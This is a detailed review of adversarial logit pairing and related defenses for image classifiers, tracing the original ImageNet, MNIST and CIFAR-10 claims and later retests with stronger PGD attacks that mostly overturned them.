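Kannan and colleagues called LSQ and CLP competitive with adversarial training, considering how little computation they need. This is fair for black-box attacks, where LSQ beat M-PGD by 0.8 points on MNIST and CLP beat it by 0.4 on SVHN. Both methods did worse against white-box attacks. On MNIST, the LSQ network got 13.6% of attacked images wrong, twice M-PGD's 6.8%. On SVHN, CLP was 5.3 points behind M-PGD. There are no ImageNet results for either method.

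Both methods also relied on Gaussian noise in the training images, and on MNIST the noise alone had a large effect. A network trained with noise but no logit penalty kept about 25% accuracy under the 40-step attack, while an ordinary network kept almost none. The penalty therefore accounts for at most about 61 points of LSQ's 86.4%. The researchers stressed that they added the noise only during training, so the attack Athalye's group had used to break defenses that add randomness at test time did not apply.

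They took the 25% as a hint that other simple changes to training might also produce robustness, and they pointed out that it was 2.5 times what random guessing would achieve. Guessing is not a very useful comparison, since an attack can push a classifier well below chance. Training with noise may instead have made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them, and a single 40-step run per image can't distinguish this from real robustness.

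### Scaling up to ImageNet

The paper's most ambitious experiments were on ImageNet. To allow comparison with earlier work, Kannan and colleagues used InceptionV3, the architecture that Kurakin's group had trained on one-step attacks. They trained on 53 workers with one graphics processor each, with 50 contributing gradients at any time and three as spares. Each worker handled 32 images, for a total batch of 1,600, and training took about six days. When they let workers update the model without waiting for one another, some gradients were out of date by the time they arrived, and training converged poorly.

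To test the finished networks they used four attack procedures:

- a single gradient step
- a small random move followed by a single gradient step
- repeated gradient steps starting from the clean image
- PGD, which adds a random start

They ran each procedure with two kinds of target, a random wrong class and the class with the lowest predicted probability, for eight attacks in total. They varied the settings up to an $\epsilon$ of 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and 10 steps, and reported the lowest accuracy that any attack produced. In the table, top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class has the largest logit, and top-5 accuracy counts it as correct if that class's logit is among the five largest.

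| Training method | White-box top-1 | White-box top-5 | Black-box top-1 | Black-box top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7% | 4.4% | – | – |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 6.5% | 47.1% | 74.3% |
| Adversarial training on one-step attacks | 1.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| M-PGD, InceptionV3 | 3.9% | 10.3% | 36.5% | 62.3% |
| ALP, InceptionV3 | 27.9% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 74.0% |
| ALP, ResNet-101 | 30.2% | 55.8% | 36.0% | 62.2% |

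Clean accuracy dropped to 72% with adversarial logit pairing. Kurakin and colleagues had measured 78.4% for the same architecture with ordinary training and 77.6% after one-step adversarial training, so the drop was around six points. Kannan's group thought the gain in accuracy under attack easily outweighed it.

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" tested only one other architecture, ResNet-101, because computing time was limited. ResNet-101 reached 30.2% accuracy against white-box attacks, slightly better than InceptionV3. No M-PGD version of it was trained for comparison, so this result doesn't show how much pairing helped on that network.

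### Two baselines, 1.5% and 3.9%

The paper's abstract describes an improvement "from 1.5% to 27.9%", and its discussion calls this a twentyfold gain over the previous state of the art. The 1.5% belongs to the older defense by Kurakin and colleagues, which trained on one-step attacks. ALP differs from that defense both in training on multi-step attacks and in adding the pairing penalty. Comparing ALP with M-PGD, which scored 3.9%, isolates the effect of the penalty, which added 24 points and multiplied accuracy by about seven.

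The first published retest repeated the confusion. Engstrom and colleagues write that the ALP paper claimed 1.5% accuracy for the defense of Mądry's group, but the ALP paper's closest match to that defense is M-PGD, listed at 3.9%.

The 1.5% also seems to come from a different attack. Kurakin and colleagues had published accuracies of 1.5% top-1 and 5.5% top-5 for their network, and 0.7% and 4.4% for an ordinary one, and the ALP paper repeats all four numbers. Their attack aimed at the least likely class and, by their formula, took 20 steps of 1/255 at this $\epsilon$. An attack with ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel just as far, but it updates its direction half as often. The older defense was therefore probably tested with twice as many steps as ALP was. The difference could matter a good deal for a score of 27.9%, though it matters little for one already close to zero.

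The researchers took the 3.9% baseline as proof that adversarial training with PGD could work on ImageNet. Training did converge, but the resulting network had very little robustness. In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues note that others went on to scale white-box defenses to ImageNet successfully. If better training could have raised the baseline, part of the 24-point gap reflects a weak M-PGD network rather than the benefit of pairing.

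### Mixup and label smoothing

Kannan and colleagues compared ALP with label smoothing and mixup, two methods that also make a classifier less confident but take less computation. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets a label with the same split. Earlier work had reported that each method gave some robustness. Under white-box PGD, ResNet-101's accuracy was 0.1% with mixup, 1.6% with label smoothing and 30.2% with ALP.

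The result suggests that discouraging overconfidence isn't enough to withstand even a short attack on ImageNet. It is weaker evidence about pairing because, of the three methods, only ALP trained on attacked images. An M-PGD network with label smoothing would have been a closer comparison. Kurakin and colleagues had already found some reason to doubt that smoothing would help such a network much. When they turned off label smoothing, dropout or both in their adversarially trained networks, accuracy on attacked images rose by 1 to 1.5 points.

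### Black-box results and the attack on ensemble adversarial training

The ALP paper gives two different figures for its method's accuracy against black-box attacks on ImageNet. Two tables list 46.7% for the InceptionV3 network, while the text reports an increase from 36.5% to 47.1% with ALP. The tables list 47.1% for a different defense, ensemble adversarial training, so the number in the text most likely comes from the wrong row. The discrepancy doesn't affect the paper's conclusion that the two defenses tied. With 50,000 validation images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points either way.

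Ensemble adversarial training, developed by Tramèr and colleagues, was the leading black-box defense of the time. They trained a network partly on adversarial images generated against other, fixed networks, so that masking its own gradients would not be enough to resist the attacks. Their model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on attacks and defenses, and most of the final entries built on it. For InceptionV3, they reported a worst error of 33.4% over 20 transferred attacks, which is the source of the ALP paper's 66.6% accuracy.

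Kannan and colleagues then attacked this defense with images crafted on an ALP-trained network. Their strongest attack took repeated steps from the clean image towards a random class and cut accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%.

Surprisingly, an iterative attack did best. Kurakin and colleagues had crafted attacks on one InceptionV3 network and tried them on another that differed only in its random initialization and the order of its training images. Of the one-step attacks that fooled the first network, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 13% of iterative attacks towards the least likely class. Iterative attacks seemed to fit the quirks of one network too closely to transfer well. Tramèr and colleagues had likewise found that one-step attacks were the most damaging to their defense.

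Kannan's group suggested that the network they crafted the images on made the difference, because it had trained on multi-step attacks. The earlier papers support this to some extent. Mądry and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy on images crafted on a copy with ordinary training and 64.2% on images crafted on a copy with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks produced weaker images than undefended networks. But Kannan's group did not report the same attack with images crafted on the M-PGD network, so it is unclear whether pairing contributed.

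The drop to 47.1% stands even if ALP provides no robustness at all, because the ALP network was used only to generate the altered images. Each image stayed within the limit, and the figure is the share that the other defense labelled correctly. A stronger attack could only lower that figure, and one later did. In the revised version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues cite a newer transfer attack, unrelated to ALP, that causes an error rate of at least 78% on all their networks, which leaves an accuracy of 22% or less.

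ALP's own scores, 46.7% and the white-box 27.9%, have no such protection, because they are only upper bounds.

### How far a ten-step test can go

In the ImageNet experiments, the ALP network kept 27.9% accuracy under the eight attacks with at most 10 steps, while the M-PGD network kept 3.9%. The difference is real, but it could arise either because the ALP network has fewer adversarial examples within the perturbation limit or because they are harder to find with a short search.

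Ten steps is a short search, because crossing a pixel's whole range takes sixteen. If PGD starts each pixel at a uniformly random point in the range and the gradient always points to the same edge, 37.5% of the pixels cannot reach that edge within ten steps. An attack that starts from the clean image needs only eight steps to reach the edge, which leaves two spare steps if the gradient changes direction.

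The ALP paper does not show whether its attacks had converged after 10 steps. A month before it came out, Athalye and colleagues had published a paper in which they ran attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each needed to converge.

An older result shows how a failed attack can make a vulnerable network look robust. Kurakin and colleagues ran two 20-step iterative attacks on an InceptionV3 network with no adversarial training. The attack towards the least likely class reduced accuracy to 0.7%, so adversarial examples existed for nearly every image, but the untargeted attack left accuracy at 25.9%. That is within two points of ALP's later score, even though this network had no defence. Kannan's group avoided this particular failure by using targeted attacks. An untargeted attack has the easier task in principle, but the earlier result gave them a practical reason to prefer targeted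 ones.

Athalye and colleagues had also listed five signs that a defense is only obstructing the attacker's search:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- A larger $\epsilon$ does not lead to more successful attacks.

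They noted that Mądry's group had run tests for all of these. The ALP paper's tables let a reader check only one, which is whether white-box attacks reduce accuracy more than black-box attacks. ALP passes, with 27.9% accuracy under white-box attacks and 46.7% under black-box attacks. The other four would require results for individual attacks, larger perturbations or random sampling, which the paper doesn't report for ImageNet.

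The Google group released code and ImageNet models, but told Engstrom and colleagues privately that the published results came from different, unreleased models. Outsiders therefore could not test the original networks.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. They wrote that their defenses had no certification, which was hard to scale and, with some methods, gave tight bounds only for networks trained to suit them. They also warned that logit pairing was not yet enough to secure a real system and that someone might develop attacks against it. Because the pairing penalty does not depend on which attack generates the images, they expected that defenders could combine it with stronger attacks as these appeared. But four months later, the same PGD attack with more steps reduced the released model to 0.6% accuracy.

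## Retests on ImageNet: stronger attacks and stronger baselines

Two groups followed up on the ImageNet results in 2018. In July, Engstrom and colleagues ran a longer attack on a network the Google group had released. In December, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, returned to the baseline that had scored 3.9%, plain adversarial training, and reached 49.7% without a pairing penalty.

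### 1,000 steps against the released network

Engstrom and colleagues used an existing attack, PGD, but ran it for more steps. In the evaluation code released with the models, they raised the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100, which alone lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of standard PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps at an $\epsilon$ of 16/255, stopping earlier if the attack converged.

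| Attack on the released ALP network | Accuracy | Attacker success |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted at a random class | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Untargeted | 0.1% | 99.9% |

They attacked an ordinary network in the same way, and both networks had roughly 0% accuracy at this limit, though the attack generally took more steps to converge against the ALP network.

For 99.9% of the test images, Engstrom and colleagues could produce an altered version within the permitted limits that the released network mislabelled. This is conclusive evidence that the released network is not robust to such changes.

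Under the targeted attack, the network's accuracy was 0.6% and the attacker succeeded on 98.6% of images. On the remaining 0.8%, the network gave a label that was neither correct nor the attacker's target. Kannan's group had reported accuracy, so 0.6% is the figure to compare with their 27.9%. The 98.6% is arguably more worrying, because an attacker could choose almost any wrong label and get it.

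Researchers define the success of an untargeted attack in different ways. The 99.9% in the table is 100% minus the accuracy. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) counts only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack. Suppose a network gets 50 of 100 clean images right and 25 right under attack. The attacker succeeds on 75 of 100 images by the simpler definition, which includes the 50 that the network got wrong without an attack, but on 25 of 50 by the stricter one. The choice hardly matters when accuracy is as low as 0.1%, but the simpler definition can make a mediocre attack on a mediocre classifier look impressive.

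### Whether the result applies to the unreleased networks

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result for the released network. They were still investigating the unreleased models that had produced their own figures when Engstrom and colleagues published their note.

The released network differed from the one behind the 27.9% in at least three ways:

- It was a ResNet-v2-50 for images of 64×64 pixels. The original was an InceptionV3, which normally takes images of 299×299.
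- Its training loss had no cross-entropy term for attacked images.
- It was probably a much weaker classifier. Dong and colleagues measured 49.0% clean accuracy for a public ALP ResNet-50, which is likely to be the same network. The ALP paper reports 72%.

The missing loss term is the best reason to think that the original network was more robust than the released one, because adversarial training is the part of the method with the most evidence behind it. But adversarial training alone had produced only 3.9% accuracy under the short attack. Adding the logit pairing penalty raised that to 27.9%, and the released network had relied on the same penalty.

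Later evaluations do not settle the question. *evaluating logit pairing methods*, the code Mosbach and colleagues published with their paper, covers one released ALP network and others they trained on smaller datasets. Dong and colleagues also used public models. The 27.9% therefore remains an upper bound from a ten-step test of a network that none of these groups could attack. Engstrom's result does not refute that figure, but it removes most of the reason to trust it, because a somewhat longer run of the same attack was enough to reveal the related model's weakness.

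Citations of the ALP paper also differ on where it appeared. Xie and colleagues list it as a paper at NIPS 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, while Dong and colleagues, a year later, cite it as a preprint.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) reports results for another ALP network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which did no better. Its accuracy was 56.2% on clean images, 0.4% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training without pairing also came close to zero in the same tests, with 5.5% under PGD and 0.2% under AutoAttack. ALP did not make this network robust, but these results don't show that pairing caused the failure, particularly as ALP did slightly better than adversarial training in the same study's CIFAR-10 tests.

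ALP did have a measurable benefit outside adversarial attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) tested a public ResNet-50 fine-tuned with ALP on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the dataset. The test measured how often the predicted label flipped under mild everyday disturbances, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. With ALP, the flip rate was 41% lower in relative terms. The paper describes ALP as bypassed, with "unclear value as an adversarial defense", but argues that this is no reason to dismiss it altogether. However, the gain is little evidence of robustness to an attacker, because everyday disturbances are not chosen to fool the network.

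### Adversarial training without pairing

Kannan's group had presented ALP as a large improvement on adversarial training, which by their measurements barely worked on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the released ALP network, but they repeated the result for adversarial training without testing it.

Xie and colleagues showed that adversarial training could do far better. Their procedure was close to the original method of Mądry's group. For each batch of images, PGD took 30 steps against the current network, changing each pixel value by 1 per step and by at most 16 in total, on a scale from 0 to 255. It started from a random point within that limit in 80% of the batches and from the clean image in the rest. The network trained only on the attacked images. As in the ALP paper, the attacks in both training and testing were targeted, with the target class chosen at random.

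Training on 128 graphics processors took Xie and colleagues about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for the deeper ResNet-152.

They then tested the networks on all 50,000 validation images with PGD attacks of between 10 and 2,000 steps. The table gives the accuracies they report:

| Network | Clean images | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | – | 49.7% | – | – |
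| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | – | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with feature denoising | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The ResNet-101 result is the closest comparison with ALP because Kannan's group also trained a ResNet-101. Their model scored 30.2% with pairing, and Xie's scored 49.7% without it.

After 2,000 steps, ResNet-152 had lost about a quarter of its ten-step accuracy, so here too a short test had overstated the network's robustness. But its accuracy was still 39.2%, higher than that of either ALP network after ten steps. Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which suggests that running the same attack for longer would not have lowered it much further.

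They mainly wanted to change the network itself. They had noticed that an attacked image produces noisy activity in a network's intermediate layers, in irrelevant areas of the picture. They added *denoising blocks* at four points in the network to try to remove this noise. For each position, a block averages the features at all positions, giving more weight to similar ones. It then passes the result through a small learned layer and adds it to the original features, so that the network doesn't lose useful detail.

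The blocks raised the accuracy of ResNet-152 by 3.2 points under the 10-step attack and 3.4 points under the 2,000-step attack. Blocks that added the same number of parameters without any averaging helped less than every type of averaging the group tried, so the gain was not just due to a larger network. Still, the gain was small compared with that from adversarial training alone.

A side experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that a ranking under 10 steps of PGD can reverse under 100. They entered a different network with denoising blocks in a 2018 competition on attacks and defenses. Under 10 steps it scored 56.0%, slightly better than the denoising ResNet-152 at 55.7%. Under 100 steps it scored 40.4%, five points below the ResNet-152.

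The competition also helped check for gradient masking, because the attackers had no access to the network and so masked gradients could not have weakened their attacks. The perturbation limit was 32, twice the limit used in training, and an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The entry came first, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers. In a similar test with five attacks from the previous year's competition, the plain ResNet-152 had 43.1% accuracy, and the previous year's winning defense had 0.04%.

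Dong and colleagues later directly compared the denoising network with the public ALP network. They ran untargeted white-box attacks on eight ImageNet models, using 1,000 images and 20 steps for the iterative attacks. The denoising network did better than all the others, including ALP.

### What differed between the two set-ups

Xie and colleagues caution that their comparison with ALP is between whole systems. The same is true of a comparison with M-PGD, where almost every part of the set-up differs:

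| | Kannan and colleagues, M-PGD | Xie and colleagues, no denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | InceptionV3 | ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 |
| Training images | half clean, half attacked | attacked only |
| PGD steps in training | not given | 30 |
| Images per batch | 1,600 | 4,096 |
| Optimizer | RMSProp | stochastic gradient descent |
| Processors | 50 P100s at a time | 128 V100s |
| Training time | about 6 days | 38 and 52 hours |
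| Accuracy, 10-step targeted attack | 3.9% | 49.7% and 52.5% |

The tests also differed slightly. The 3.9% is the worst result from eight attacks, while Xie's figures come from PGD with random targets, which the group found to be the strongest of several attacks they tried. Their ten steps were slightly smaller, at 1.6 instead of 2, so a pixel could move by at most 16, half the width of its permitted range, compared with 20 in the ALP tests. This makes Xie's ten-step attack a little weaker, but it can't explain much of the 46-point gap, since their ResNet-152 kept 39.2% accuracy when the attack had 2,000 steps.

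Architecture is not a promising explanation either. When Kannan's group switched from InceptionV3 to ResNet-101, ALP gained only 2.3 points.

The mix of training images could matter more, but the only evidence, from Kannan and colleagues' own trials, favours their half-and-half batches.

That leaves the strength of the attack used in training as an obvious possible cause. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, varied it on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on one or two steps of PGD had 0% accuracy under their strongest attack, while a network trained on four steps had 45.9%. More steps hardly helped, with sixteen giving 46.1%. So there can be a threshold of attack strength below which adversarial training produces no robustness.

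The M-PGD network doesn't fit this pattern well, though. Qin and colleagues point out that networks trained on too weak an attack typically do well against weak attacks and collapse under strong ones, but M-PGD failed the ten-step test outright. It may have been poorly optimized, given the different batch size, optimizer and training schedule. Neither group ran the experiments that would separate these causes.

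Whatever the cause, adversarial training could do better than 3.9% on ImageNet. Adding the pairing penalty to M-PGD had gained 24 points over that figure, but Xie and colleagues gained 46 without the penalty by changing the rest of the set-up. They did not try adding the penalty to their own set-up, so their results don't show whether pairing would also improve a strong baseline.

### Xie's networks under untargeted attack

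All of Xie's white-box results are for targeted attacks, so they are open to the objection Engstrom and colleagues raised against ALP. Qin and colleagues tested how much this mattered. They attacked the two ResNet-152 networks Xie's group had published on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts per attack. Each attack raised the largest wrong logit relative to the correct one, which they had found to be more effective than raising the cross-entropy.

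| Network, $\epsilon$ = 16/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Attacker success, random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-152 with feature denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |

The attack failed on about 60% of the images when it had to produce one particular class, but it cut the networks' accuracy to between 6% and 8% when any wrong label counted as success. Their earlier scores of around 40% were therefore accurate for targeted attacks but a very loose upper bound on robustness in the ordinary sense, where no permitted change should alter the label.

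This weakens the case for Xie's networks but doesn't restore the case for ALP. The released ALP network had also failed against targeted attacks, and an untargeted attack had reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. There are no published ImageNet results for the original M-PGD and ALP networks under untargeted attack to compare with these.

Xie's networks may have been weak because they had trained only on targeted attacks, or because the perturbation limit of 16/255 is too large. Qin and colleagues favoured the second explanation, partly because of results from their own method, *local linearity regularization*. It penalizes departures from a straight-line approximation of the loss around each training image, so that an attacker's gradients stay informative and short attacks are enough during training. At 16/255, this method did no better than Xie's networks under untargeted attack, with 6.1% accuracy,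 and its clean accuracy was only 51.2%.

Qin and colleagues also looked at the attacked images. In a photograph of a bobsled, the attack had removed the curb beside the sled and added faint shapes to the white background. Changes like these are visible and can add parts of other objects to the picture, so it isn't clear that a classifier which changes its answer has made a mistake. This suggests that tests at 16/255, which had become the usual limit for ImageNet, were measuring something other than resistance to imperceptible changes. A few pictures can't establish where the limit should be, though, and Qin and colleagues presented the point as a matter for debate.

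At a quarter of that limit, the results looked very different. Qin and colleagues trained three ResNet-152 networks for an $\epsilon$ of 4/255 and ran the same untargeted attack:

| Training method, $\epsilon$ = 4/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Local linearity regularization | 72.7% | 47.0% |

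Denoising no longer helped. Attacks towards a random class now succeeded on at most 0.5% of images for all three networks, but an untargeted attack could make them mislabel more than half of all images. An evaluator who looked only at the targeted success rate would have concluded that the networks were almost perfectly secure.

### ImageNet robustness today

Researchers have since largely settled on untargeted attacks at 4/255. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) calls this the most common set-up for ImageNet models and harder to defend against than the targeted attacks used in earlier work. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit, and by 2024 the best score was just under 60%.

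Adversarial training is still the usual method. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, compares four robust networks, all trained at 4/255 with three-step PGD, to 17 others from near the top of the leaderboard. Much of the progress has come from scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) points to strong results from larger architectures such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. The large networks of this kind in the 2026 study were trained for 300 epochs with heavy data augmentation.

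Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, especially in smaller networks. *Generalist++* (2025) reports 64.0% clean accuracy for a ResNet-50 after standard adversarial training at 4/255. Its method, which aims to reduce the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, raises clean accuracy to 65.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points.

A leaderboard score near 60% can't be compared directly with ALP's 27.9% because the attacks differ. The leaderboard attacker may change each pixel only a quarter as much, which makes defense easier, but may aim for any wrong class and uses a much stronger search, which makes it harder. Qin's results suggest how much the pixel limit alone can matter. Under the same untargeted attack, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 had 39.7% accuracy at 4/255, and Xie's had 6.3% at 16/255.

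## Controlled retraining on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Mosbach and colleagues isolated the effect of logit pairing, which the ImageNet comparisons could not do. On each of the three smaller datasets, they trained one architecture with and without each penalty, then attacked the networks with far longer runs of PGD than Kannan's group had used. The apparent robustness of CLP and LSQ almost disappeared. ALP kept a small advantage over adversarial training in only some set-ups.

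### The networks and the attacks

The ALP networks were trained on three mixtures of images: clean only, half clean and half attacked, and attacked only. For each mixture, another network was trained without the pairing penalty. Training on the half-and-half mixture without the penalty is called M-PGD.

The Google group had not released any CLP or LSQ networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, adding Gaussian noise to the training images as the original paper had done. They trained every network from scratch instead of fine-tuning one already trained on ImageNet, to see what the penalties themselves contributed.

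Each network then faced PGD at its default settings, with one random start, and at much stronger ones:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
| Limit $\epsilon$, out of 255 | 76.5 | 16 | 16 |
| Attack's goal | any wrong class | any wrong class | a random wrong class |
| Default attack | 40 steps of 2.55 | 10 steps of 2 | 10 steps of 2 |
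| Strongest attack | 200 steps of 50 | 400 steps of 4 | 400 steps of 4 |
| Random starts, strongest attack | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

The default attack on MNIST is the one from the ALP paper. To find stronger settings, Mosbach and colleagues ran a grid search over the step size and the number of steps. For MNIST they chose a step size of 50, almost two thirds of the perturbation limit. Such large steps have an advantage if the loss has many small peaks. An attack with steps of 2.55 tends to climb the nearest peak and stay there. With steps of 50, a pixel can cross its whole permitted range in four steps, so the attack can leave a small peak and search elsewhere.

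Restarts help for a similar reason. Suppose a single run has a probability $q$ of fooling the network on a particular image. The probability that $r$ independent runs all fail is

$$(1-q)^r$$

If a single run succeeds with probability $q = 1/1000$, then 100 runs all fail about 90% of the time, and 10,000 runs all fail less than 0.01% of the time. So 10,000 restarts can expose adversarial examples that 100 restarts would usually miss, and the accuracies on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet may be looser upper bounds than those on MNIST. More restarts also take more computing time. At full length, the strongest MNIST attack computes two million gradients per image, 50,000 times as many as the default.

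Partly for this reason, the tests used only 1,000 images from each dataset, so an accuracy near 10% or 90% has a sampling error of about one percentage point. There are no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary by chance, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The limit of 16/255 is also twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, which is one reason even the adversarially trained networks score poorly there.

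### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

The table shows the adversarial accuracy of the two low-compute methods as the attack gets stronger. The attack in the middle column uses the larger step size and number of steps but still only one random start.

| Dataset | Method | Default attack | Stronger steps, one start | Stronger steps, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CLP | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
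| MNIST | LSQ | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLP | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSQ | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CLP | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LSQ | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

On MNIST, both changes to the attack were necessary. The stronger steps lowered LSQ's accuracy by about 32 points, and the restarts lowered it by another 34. With the stronger steps but only one start, LSQ's measured accuracy would have been 39%, nearly eight times the final figure. On the other two datasets, the stronger steps caused most of the drop in accuracy.

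The strongest attack lowered the accuracy of the MNIST network trained only on attacked images by seven points, from 95.2% to 88.0%, compared with 66 points for the network trained with LSQ. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that CLP and LSQ distort the loss around each image, which makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

On Tiny ImageNet, an undefended network kept 0.4% accuracy under the strongest attack, so CLP and LSQ were ahead of it by three or four images out of 1,000. Their clean accuracy was also lower, at 48.5% for CLP and 49.4% for LSQ against 53.0% for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced clean accuracy more, from 83.0% to 73.9%.

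The retraining evidently did not reproduce the original LSQ network exactly, which leaves a gap in this evidence. Kannan's group had reported 86.4% for LSQ on MNIST under the default attack, but the retrained network scored only 70.6% under the same attack. Nobody outside the Google group could test the original network. Still, anyone relying on the 86.4% figure would need to show that it holds under more than one 40-step run, and the original paper does not show this.

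### Whether pairing adds to adversarial training

ALP held up much better. The next table shows accuracy under the strongest attack for each mixture of training images. On Tiny ImageNet, the attacks used to train these networks targeted the least likely class.

| Dataset | Training images | Without pairing | With pairing | Change (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
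| MNIST | clean | 0.0% | 88.9% | +88.9 | −0.7 |
| MNIST | half attacked | 88.2% | 89.9% | +1.7 | −0.8 |
| MNIST | all attacked | 88.0% | 85.7% | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 0.0% | 10.7% | +10.7 | −11.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | half attacked | 7.3% | 10.5% | +3.2 | −3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | all attacked | 6.7% | 6.4% | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | clean | 0.4% | 0.8% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | half attacked | 9.4% | 13.5% | +4.1 | −1.1 |
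| Tiny ImageNet | all attacked | 16.3% | 16.5% | +0.2 | −4.2 |

Pairing improved the half-and-half mixture on all three datasets. Kannan's group mainly recommended this version, so the result gives some support to their paper's central idea. However, the gains are far smaller than the 24 points they had reported on ImageNet. The 1.7-point gain on MNIST could easily come from the choice of test images. The gains on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are between two and three times the sampling error of the difference, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain them, but chance in training still could.

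When the network trained only on attacked images, pairing did not help. The small changes on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are well within sampling error, and on MNIST the network with pairing did worse.

Pairing may help only the half-and-half mixture because it compensates for the clean images. Only half of that mixture's cross-entropy loss comes from attacked images, and the pairing penalty gives them more weight. The Tiny ImageNet results fit this explanation, since replacing the clean images with attacked ones raised accuracy from 9.4% to 16.3%, more than pairing did, and adding pairing then gave no further improvement. The CIFAR-10 results do not fit. Training only on attacked images gave slightly lower accuracy than the mixture, 6.7% against 7.3%, yet pairing still raised the mixture's accuracy by three points.

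Even on Tiny ImageNet, someone who cares a lot about clean accuracy might reasonably prefer the network trained with pairing. Pairing gained 4.1 points for a loss of 1.1 in clean accuracy, while removing the clean images gained 6.9 points for a loss of 5.1.

The most surprising results in the table are for the networks trained on clean images with pairing. They had no cross-entropy loss on attacked images, which was one of Engstrom and colleagues' objections, yet they matched or slightly beat adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On those datasets, it was enough to classify the clean images correctly and keep the attacked logits close to the clean ones. The same method failed almost completely on Tiny ImageNet.

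Mosbach and colleagues report two sets of results for that last network without explaining the difference. Their main results list 53.5% clean accuracy and 0.8% accuracy under the strongest attack, while their appendix lists 51.5% and 0.3%. The conclusion is the same either way.

On MNIST, they write that pairing on clean images improves on adversarial training by 1.7 points, but their table gives 88.9% against 88.2% and 88.0%, an improvement of 0.7 to 0.9 points. The 1.7-point improvement is for the half-and-half mixture.

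### Real robustness or a harder search

An accuracy of 13.5% is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so pairing could be distorting the loss surface as CLP and LSQ do, but to a smaller degree. Mosbach and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the gain is real robustness or only an effect of this distortion.

Their tables allow a partial check. If pairing only made adversarial examples harder to find, its lead over the matching baseline should shrink as the search gets longer. The table shows that lead in percentage points:

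| Dataset | Training images | Default attack | Stronger steps, one start | Stronger steps, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | half attacked | +1.6 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| MNIST | all attacked | +1.4 | +1.1 | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | half attacked | +3.2 | +3.5 | +3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | all attacked | +3.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | half attacked | +1.2 | +5.2 | +4.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | all attacked | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

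For networks trained only on attacked images, pairing's lead shrank under stronger tests. On CIFAR-10, a default test would have shown a three-point gain from pairing, but a longer test removes it. On MNIST, pairing still seemed to help after 200 large steps from one starting point, and it fell behind only when restarts were added. This looks like a small-scale version of the pattern with CLP and LSQ.

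For the half-and-half mixture, the lead held steady on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and grew on Tiny ImageNet. This is some evidence that the gain there is real, but it isn't conclusive. All three columns come from the same kind of attack, and a different method might succeed where PGD fails even with 100 restarts.

### The fine-tuned model from the Google group

Mosbach and colleagues also attacked an ALP model that the Google group had trained on full ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Its training used clean images, with logit pairing against attacks aimed at the least likely class. This model is different from the one whose accuracy Engstrom and colleagues had reduced to 0.6%.

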